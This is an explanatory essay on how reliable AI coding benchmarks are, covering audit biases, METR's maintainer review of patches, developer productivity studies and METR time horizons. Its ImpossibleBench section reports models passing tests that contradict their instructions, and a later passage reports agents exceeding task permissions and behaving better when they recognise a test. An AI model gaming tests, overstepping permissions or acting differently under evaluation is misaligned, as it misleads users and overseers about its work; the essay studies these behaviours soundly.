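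Zhu and colleagues found other errors of similar size. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its checks were too narrow. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing a single task. OSWorld, a test of computer use, understated performance because changes to websites since its release had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section. This lowered the best open agent's score in that section by 28 points.

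### Why auditing only failures raises scores

Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 items, but ten of its 30 failures are on impossible items and seven of its passes are wrong solutions that weak tests accepted. Auditors who check only the failures will remove the ten impossible items and report 70 out of 90, or 77.8%. If they also check the passes, they will count the seven wrong solutions as failures and report 63 out of 90, or 70%. The original score was correct only because the two kinds of error cancelled out, so the partial audit made it less accurate.

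An audit of a model's failures can raise its score, by removing failed items or changing failures to passes, but cannot lower it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified and four of the six physics audits by the Yale-led team mainly examined items that one model had trouble with, so any passes wrongly given to that model stayed in its score.

Choosing which items to audit based on one model's failures also favours that model over others. Suppose a second model also passes 70 of the 100 items, including four of the ten that the auditors removed. Its score becomes 66 out of 90, or 73.3%, which is 4.4 points behind the first model. The second model may have failed just as many faulty items, but the auditors did not review some of them. This selection method may have helped GPT-5.6 Sol reach first place on the corrected version of PHYBench, where its failures determined which questions the physicists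 checked.

The simplest remedy is to audit a random sample of passes as well. If reviewers check 60 random passes and find them all deserved, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all passes are undeserved. A fuller audit can lower scores. After ScienceAgentBench's makers fixed the faults that BenchGuard had helped to find, one small model's success rate rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, but a further-trained version of it fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on another measure.

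Reviewers should also judge an item before they see how any model did on it, because a fluent but incorrect answer can persuade them that the answer key is wrong. OpenAI's engineers reviewed SWE-bench Pro in this order, but the Yale-led team's reviewers saw the model's answer and an AI's opinion from the start.

Auditors should decide which faults disqualify an item before they calculate new scores, because otherwise they could pick the rule that gives the more convenient figure. In the study by Wang and colleagues, removing all flagged items raised the best system's score on SWE-bench Verified by 11.6 points, while removing only those with major faults raised it by 4.9.

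Audits also need checking, since repairs can introduce new errors. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) documents five kinds of failure in one team's audit software. In one case, the software could read only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. In another, the team introduced a bug while repairing an earlier fault. The team now requires such software to read at least 95% of the answers before anyone relies on the results.

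### Whether AI auditors share the models' mistakes

An AI auditor may have the same misconceptions as the models being tested, because they were trained on much the same text. If both give the same wrong answer, the auditor will mark the answer key as wrong, and removing the item will raise the models' scores. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as their auditor, and several of the systems whose scores rose ran on other Claude models. Land and Bikel left out models whose results were nearly identical, but the most similar remaining pair still had a correlation of 0.78, so their 114 models amount to far fewer independent sources of evidence.

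Many findings, however, don't depend on the auditor's opinion. Anyone can open two files and see that the instructions and the solution name different data. People unconnected with the auditor confirmed the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench and had already fixed many of the faults in Terminal-Bench 2. In FrontierMath, human reviewers ultimately identified more faulty problems than the AI-assisted check had flagged.

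Wang and colleagues also tested whether their auditor was simply flagging whatever AI systems had failed, and found that it reported major faults in a fair number of items that the systems had passed. This rules out only the simplest form of the problem, because an auditor can make the same mistake as a model without seeing the model's result.

Using models from different companies helps somewhat, because they find different faults. In the BIXBench audit, only GPT-5.4 reported graders biased towards one method. Human experts also share blind spots, as the two dropped samples showed. Repeating the process that produced an answer key doesn't protect against the blind spots of models or experts. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which models apply written rules, traces errors that occur in both the original calculation of the reference answers and its later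 replay.

The objection is therefore weak when files contradict each other and much stronger when the right answer is in dispute. Medical and safety items often involve judgement, and Auto Benchmark Audit reported the most faults in these fields, with the least human confirmation. A person with the relevant training should decide those cases.

### Items made impossible on purpose

Impossible items spoil a measurement when they are accidental, but researchers can also create them deliberately to detect models that take shortcuts. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An honest model would score 0%, because passing the tests required violating the instructions.

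GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks and 54% of another. On altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, it passed 2.9% in the first of the two versions. More capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, although newer Claude models passed fewer than an older one. A model that scores well on an ordinary coding test may therefore have passed some of the tasks without solving them.

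The results depended strongly on the conditions. In the second version of the LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting the models report a faulty task and stop cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but affected Claude Opus 4.1 much less. When the models could not see the tests, they passed almost none of the impossible tasks. SWE-bench normally hides its tests, so these rates don't mean that half of the passes on the ordinary benchmark are false.

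AI companies now run similar tests on their own models. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. OpenAI built the test after agents in an internal evaluation exceeded the limits of their tasks in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *Ship a Full-Stack App with One Prompt*, a blog post by the developer platform Puter, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can prove. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, so the 0% rate is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the 48% rate is of bad behaviour.

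## Code that passes the tests but would not be merged: the METR maintainer study

To be merged, a change must satisfy the project's maintainers, who want code that works, is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a change passes hidden tests, which is easier to check. Even if every faulty item were repaired, a score of 60% would not mean that a model can write acceptable fixes for 60% of issues.

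In March 2026 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written code changes that passed the tests. METR found that they would not merge about half of these changes, even after allowing for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a tool for testing Python code. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Nearly all of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests, because METR assumed a maintainer would reject any patch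 that failed them.

Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issues were open. For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style. Each maintainer could see the same issue several times with different patches, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

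The reviews differed from ordinary ones in two ways. Projects normally run automatic checks on every change, but these would not work on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. Maintainers also usually insist that a change include tests, but METR asked them to overlook missing ones, which helped the AI patches because nobody had told the models to write tests.

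### Dividing by the human acceptance rate

Code review is partly a matter of taste, and a maintainer may reject a patch that a colleague would accept. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, even though they rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

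METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the items, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

This treats 68% as the ceiling, much as an audit might treat 90% as the ceiling on a test with 10% impossible items. It assumes that maintainers turn down good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. Let *m* be the share of items on which the model's patch really is good enough, and *f* the share of bad patches that get through. The acceptance rate is then

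*r* = 0.68*m* + *f*(1 − *m*)

With *r* = 34% and *f* = 0, *m* is 50%, as in METR's calculation. If maintainers accept a tenth of the bad patches (*f* = 10%), *m* is only 41%, so the adjusted score is too high. The adjusted AI scores could also be too low, because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches from their projects' history and accepted them with little scrutiny, which would make the 68% figure too high.

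The 68% is also imprecise because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score for a raw score of 34% could be anywhere from 42% to 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

The human patches were finished work, which in most projects the author would already have revised in response to reviewers, whereas the AI patches were first attempts. The 68% therefore shows how these maintainers judge work that was once good enough to merge. It is not the usual kind of human baseline, and METR warns against using it to compare people with models.

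### The size of the gap and the reasons for rejection

Maintainer acceptance averaged 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. METR's counts imply that the five models passed the tests on a little over 55% of the items, while the maintainers accepted a little over 20%, or just over 30% after the adjustment.

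The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, it's impossible to tell whether pytest is a stricter project or had a stricter reviewer. METR also tried a more forgiving standard, passing any patch the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The adjusted scores were still about half of the automated ones.

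The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- The patch does not resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- It breaks other code in the project.
- The code is of poor quality, for example because it is verbose or ignores the project's conventions.

The first two are false positives in the ordinary sense, since the tests passed code that doesn't work. More tests could catch them. But the tests were never meant to detect poor quality, and a patch rejected for that reason may do exactly what the issue asked.

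The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without resolving the issue. Claude Opus 4 had few more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious because the code now passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved further, mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. An automated score doesn't show whether a patch needs minor cleanup or a rewrite.

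Maintainer acceptance also seemed to grow 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and counting only models that were the best available at release shrinks the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was the opposite. A blog post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, disputes METR's choice of a gently rising line for the acceptance rates, and five models are too few to settle the shape of the trend.

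### One attempt and no revision

Each model had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally read them and try again. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would remove many of the complaints about quality. The study also used old issues and the same software in every run to connect the models to the code, and its newest model dates from September 2025. It did not include Claude Fable 5 or other models that later passed 90% on the benchmark.

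How much a rejection matters depends on how long the patch takes to repair. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller, earlier study, gives a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation. The staff estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the maintainers had needed for a typical issue. The patches were therefore some help, but far less than passing the tests would suggest. The tasks were also much larger than those in the 2026 study, with human solutions changing over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17.

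### One wrongly rejected issue in 27, and most of 138 items flawed

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches on 27 issues and found only one issue (3.7%) on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. But the assumption seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, in which most of the 138 items had tests that reject correct solutions.

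The two samples were very different. OpenAI audited only items that o3 had trouble with, a group where impossible items are overrepresented. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample. Some of the models METR studied were much weaker than o3 and failed many sound items through their own mistakes.

The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether an item's tests would reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a particular patch. An unfair test therefore doesn't always cause a wrongful rejection by METR's standard. The patch may be wrong anyway, or it may work but be badly written, in which case the maintainer will reject it too.

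A rough calculation shows that both findings can be right. Suppose that OpenAI's 82 faulty items, 16.4% of the benchmark, are spread evenly across the projects, and that METR's models failed all of them. The models failed about 44% of the items on average, so faulty items would make up just over a third of the failures, or about ten of the 27 issues. Maintainers accepted slightly under 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests. If half of the patches on those ten issues worked, maintainers would accept about two of the five at that rate, compared with the one they actually accepted.

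METR's check is too small to rule out a larger problem. It found one wrongful rejection in 27 issues (3.7%), and correcting for that rate would narrow the adjusted gap by only about two points. But even if the 27 issues were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and correcting for that would cut the gap roughly in half.

### From acceptable patches to time saved

A buyer of AI coding tools probably cares less about acceptance rates than about how much work gets done, which neither kind of score measures directly. Suppose a developer can do a task by hand in 60 minutes. With an AI tool, the developer spends *c* minutes writing instructions, waiting and checking the result, and starts again by hand if the result isn't good enough. If the tool succeeds with probability *q*, the expected time is *c* + 60(1 − *q*) minutes, so the tool saves time only when *c* is less than 60*q*.

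At a success rate of 50%, the developer saves time if instructing and checking take less than 30 minutes. If maintainers would accept only half of those successes, *q* is 25% and the limit falls to 15 minutes. This calculation understates the tool's usefulness, because developers can often repair a flawed patch instead of discarding it. Still, a tool with the same benchmark score can speed developers up or slow them down, depending on how long checking takes and how fast they work without help.

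METR had already found in a randomised trial that AI slowed experienced developers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded the time each task took, including revisions after review, so they gained nothing by submitting a quick but sloppy patch.

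Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40%. At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help.

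Becker and colleagues looked for explanations in interviews and screen recordings. The developers were hard to speed up because they knew their projects very well. The projects were also large and had many unwritten conventions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. These conditions don't hold everywhere, so the trial doesn't rule out large time savings for someone writing a small new program or working in unfamiliar code.

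A follow-up from August 2025 shows that this kind of evidence can go out of date quickly and has become hard to replace. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the original trial and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both include no effect.

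METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. This supports METR's view that AI would have helped more on the missing tasks, though it can't show how much more.

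### More code, but few additional releases

Studies of company records and public code avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI. They count output instead of timing fixed tasks, and their results depend heavily on what they count.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had given an order in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To isolate the effect of AI, the team compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues in the same months, and found an increase by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of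 it was due to AI. Developers chose when and how heavily to use the tools, so even the 1.5 estimate is less certain than a result from a randomised trial.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, even though a target can encourage people to split their work into smaller pieces. The effect of adopting AI was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. The smaller effect in older repositories fits the slowdown Becker and colleagues found in mature projects.

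At this company, pull requests labelled as AI-written were merged about as often as others by the same author in the same month, and the overall merge rate was still 85% at the end of the study. That is far higher than the acceptance rates in METR's study, but developers here had newer models and could choose what to submit and revise it after comments. Merging had also become a weaker test. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, as AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the reversal rate misses many defects and is a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain.

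In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced output through later stages of software development. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: code autocompletion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

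| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Part of the drop from lines to commits may occur only because AI writes longer code for the same job. That can't explain the drop from commits to releases, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. If writing code takes 40% of the work behind a release and becomes instantaneous, the same people can produce at most 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as many releases. Later tools also take over some of the other stages, so the limit may rise.

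More app releases do not necessarily mean more app use. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The data can't show whether the additional apps are poor or users have not found them yet. They also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

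These figures measure different things, so none of them should be treated as the true value that SWE-bench Verified was trying to estimate. The benchmark tests a model working alone on a small, defined repair. The trials measure how much time skilled people save when they work with a model, and the output studies also reflect a firm's review process, its targets and the demand for its software. A model could get much better at repairs while the number of releases barely changed because nobody had time to review the code.

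Converting one measure into another therefore requires assumptions about the rest of the job. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that AI coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

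## Human working time as a scale: METR's time horizons

A score of 60% on one coding test can't be compared with 60% on another, because the tests differ in difficulty. METR has tried to measure AI progress in a more meaningful unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. This is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts an AI agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

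METR's chart of time horizons by release date became one of the best-known graphs in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share it often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion needs much more evidence than the chart provides, since the chart is based on about 230 software tasks and the working speed of the people METR hired.

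### From human times to a fitted curve

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person one second and others more than 20 hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the estimate for each AI agent takes four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people, known as baseliners, to attempt a task against the clock. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent.
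2. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. If two people finish in 1 hour and 4 hours, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
3. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. Each run counts as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. A program fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task.

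The curve has this formula, where *t* is the length of the task:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

The program finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the agent's results most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted success rate is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula of item response theory, except that each task's difficulty comes from human working time instead of the models' results.

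Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, makes a good example. METR puts its 50% horizon at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over an hour, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

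The odds of success fall gradually as tasks get longer, by a factor of 2.3 when the length quadruples. An agent with a 12-hour horizon therefore fails a fair number of one-hour tasks and completes some that would take a person several days. The last row is an extrapolation, since no task in the set is longer than 30 hours.

Many of the tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families and gives tasks in larger families less weight. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR calculates a margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of the families, tasks and runs and fitting the curve again to each sample.

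### Whose working time?

The baseliners have an average of about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Using them as baseliners would shorten the measured human time for every task, and therefore every model's time horizon, with no change in the models' performance.

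A model's time horizon also depends on how well the people being timed know the project. METR's baseliners come to each task with little or no background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Suppose a contractor needs two hours to fix a fault that the program's regular maintainer could fix in 20 minutes. If a model succeeds at such tasks half the time, its horizon is two hours based on the contractor's time and 20 minutes based on the maintainer's. METR uses times like the contractor's and says that its figures probably overestimate how long experts take in their daily work.

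The averaging method makes a smaller difference. METR uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the arithmetic mean does. For times of 1 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the arithmetic mean is 2.5. METR estimates that switching to the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%.

Failed attempts are a harder problem. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If a third person works on the task for eight hours and gives up, METR's method therefore still assigns it a length of two hours. Yet the failure suggests the task is longer, because the people who finish tend to be the fast ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included failed attempts and found that the models' horizons rose by 28–47%.

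Another objection is that the baseliners were poorly motivated. A contractor has no use for the finished program and may work more slowly than an engineer who needs it. That would make the tasks look too long and the models too capable. METR asked people to finish as quickly as possible, and *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that it paid them extra for speed or success. The bonuses weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a contractor still doesn't have an engineer's stake in the result. Dropping failed attempts would bias the estimates in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured which bias is larger.

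According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The other 26 lengths are estimates. In the original study, human attempts ended after eight hours, which probably helps explain why so few of these tasks have measured times.

By METR's analysis, 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at 12 hours could easily be a 4-hour task. Such overestimates are more common among the tasks listed as longest, because overestimating a task's length moves it toward the top of the range.

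### Steady growth and uncertain levels

The table shows METR's estimates for six models. The first four are from January 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
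| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found shorter doubling times for recent models, at 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these figures. When METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, which made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster.

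The growth rate is still much more reliable than any single horizon. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But an error that grows with task length would affect the trend. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, or if people lose interest in long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test the first possibility without more data from METR.

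The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because few tasks are hard enough to show where the model starts to fail. For this reason, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra reports that, of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. These counts are firm evidence that the model can do some very long tasks, even though its exact horizon is uncertain.

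Small statistical choices now change the estimate substantially. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves (a technique known as regularisation). A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty raised strong models' estimated horizons. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The same analysis describes an odder effect, in which better performance can lower the measured horizon. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, its 50% horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12. Perfect results on the short tasks would allow a steeper curve, which falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

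Opus 4.6's horizon also falls from 12 hours to about 7 if the calculation leaves out the 15% of tasks that are public. The difference comes almost entirely from a few optimisation problems, a type of task at which the model is especially good. Such a drop can also suggest contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. An approximate correction for errors in the human times lowers the horizon from 12 hours to 7.6, and making both changes gives about 5.3 hours. Nearly all the reasonable alternatives METR tried for recent models lowered the 50% horizon, so 12 hours is probably too high.

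Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that if the benchmark were extended with 50 new 32-hour tasks, two human attempts at each would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

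On 20 November 2026, METR published a new evaluation with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers AI research as well as the time horizon. Relying partly on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours.

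### What a long horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually complete the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long task in METR's sense is one that can't easily be divided up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

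The figures also apply only to the kinds of work tested. METR used the same method in other fields and found similar horizons in mathematics. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision. If those ratios held for a model with a 12-hour horizon in software, its horizon for such work would be only 7 to 18 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

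Even in software, the time a task takes people does not always predict how hard it is for AI. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance job in its SWE-Lancer benchmark and a model's chance of completing it, although better-paid jobs should take longer. Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original paper, could not explain this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a steady rate would appear to improve suddenly as its time horizon passed from 2 to 30 minutes.

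A time horizon of eight hours, the length of a working day, does not show that an AI agent can do a job. METR's tasks are self-contained, precisely described and gradable by software, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and unwritten goals. In the original study, agents did worse on the "messier" tasks, which were closer to those conditions. They also did much worse when reviewers graded all of their work rather than only whether it passed the tests, as with the patches that maintainers would not merge.

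METR's November evaluation included work that calls for judgement. In one exercise, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These exercises are narrow, and METR's own staff judged what was useful. Still, they involve the same kind of work that the physicists were describing when they complained that agents propose dull research problems.

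Longer time horizons also do not reduce the need for human help proportionally. METR points out that an agent needing half as many corrections may fail in more complicated ways, so each correction may take longer.

### A moving human standard

METR applies the same 50% success threshold to tasks of every length, but people fail more often on long tasks. If half of skilled people fail a 16-hour task, a model that completes it half the time is already as good as they are. A fixed success rate may therefore understate how quickly models are catching up with people.

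Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose people succeed on half of 16-hour tasks and their success rate falls slowly with task length, with a *β* of 0.3, while the model's falls faster, with a *β* of 0.6. The two success rates are equal at *t* = *h*²/16, where *t* is the task length and *h* is the model's horizon, both in hours. A model with a 4-hour horizon therefore matches people on 1-hour tasks. With an 8-hour horizon it matches them on 4-hour tasks, and with a 16-hour horizon it matches them on 16-hour tasks. Increasing the horizon by a factor of 4 has increased the task length at which the model matches people by a factor of 16.

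If people and the model had the same slope, the change would be more abrupt, because the model would be worse than people at every task length until its horizon passed theirs, and better at every length after that. METR accepts a related argument that a system with general human abilities would have an infinite horizon, so horizons should eventually grow faster than a steady doubling.

This argument depends on how often people succeed, and nobody has good figures for that. In the original study, some people gave up, while others submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit. The models had no time limit, as *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out, and a generous token budget. Using the raw human success rate would count people who quit out of boredom as unable to do the task, which would make the models look better by comparison. A proper comparison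 would need people with enough time and good reason to finish. The argument also matters more to someone forecasting when AI will overtake people than to a buyer, who has to deal with the AI's failures regardless of how often people would fail.

### Why 99% reliability is out of reach for the measurement

An agent with a 50% success rate may pass the same half of the tasks every time, or it may have an even chance on each task. The first kind is more useful because users can learn which tasks to give it. METR found a mixture of the two in GPT-5. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

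Some work is worth automating only if the agent almost never fails, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to notice. A 99% time horizon would be more relevant to such work than a 50% one. For Opus 4.6, with *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. This figure is worthless because the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so results on long tasks help determine its shape at the short end, where the real success rate may be quite different.

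METR estimates that measuring such a horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. Passing all 300 would give 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate on similar tasks was below 1%. METR's set has only 228 tasks in total, ranging in length from a second to more than 20 hours.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks that are almost free of faults. If 2% of tasks at every length are impossible or wrongly graded, even a perfect agent passes only 98%, however short the tasks are, so its 99% horizon would be zero, the same as a very poor agent's. A 2% fault rate would be excellent by the standards of the benchmarks audited in 2026, and it hardly affects a 50% horizon.

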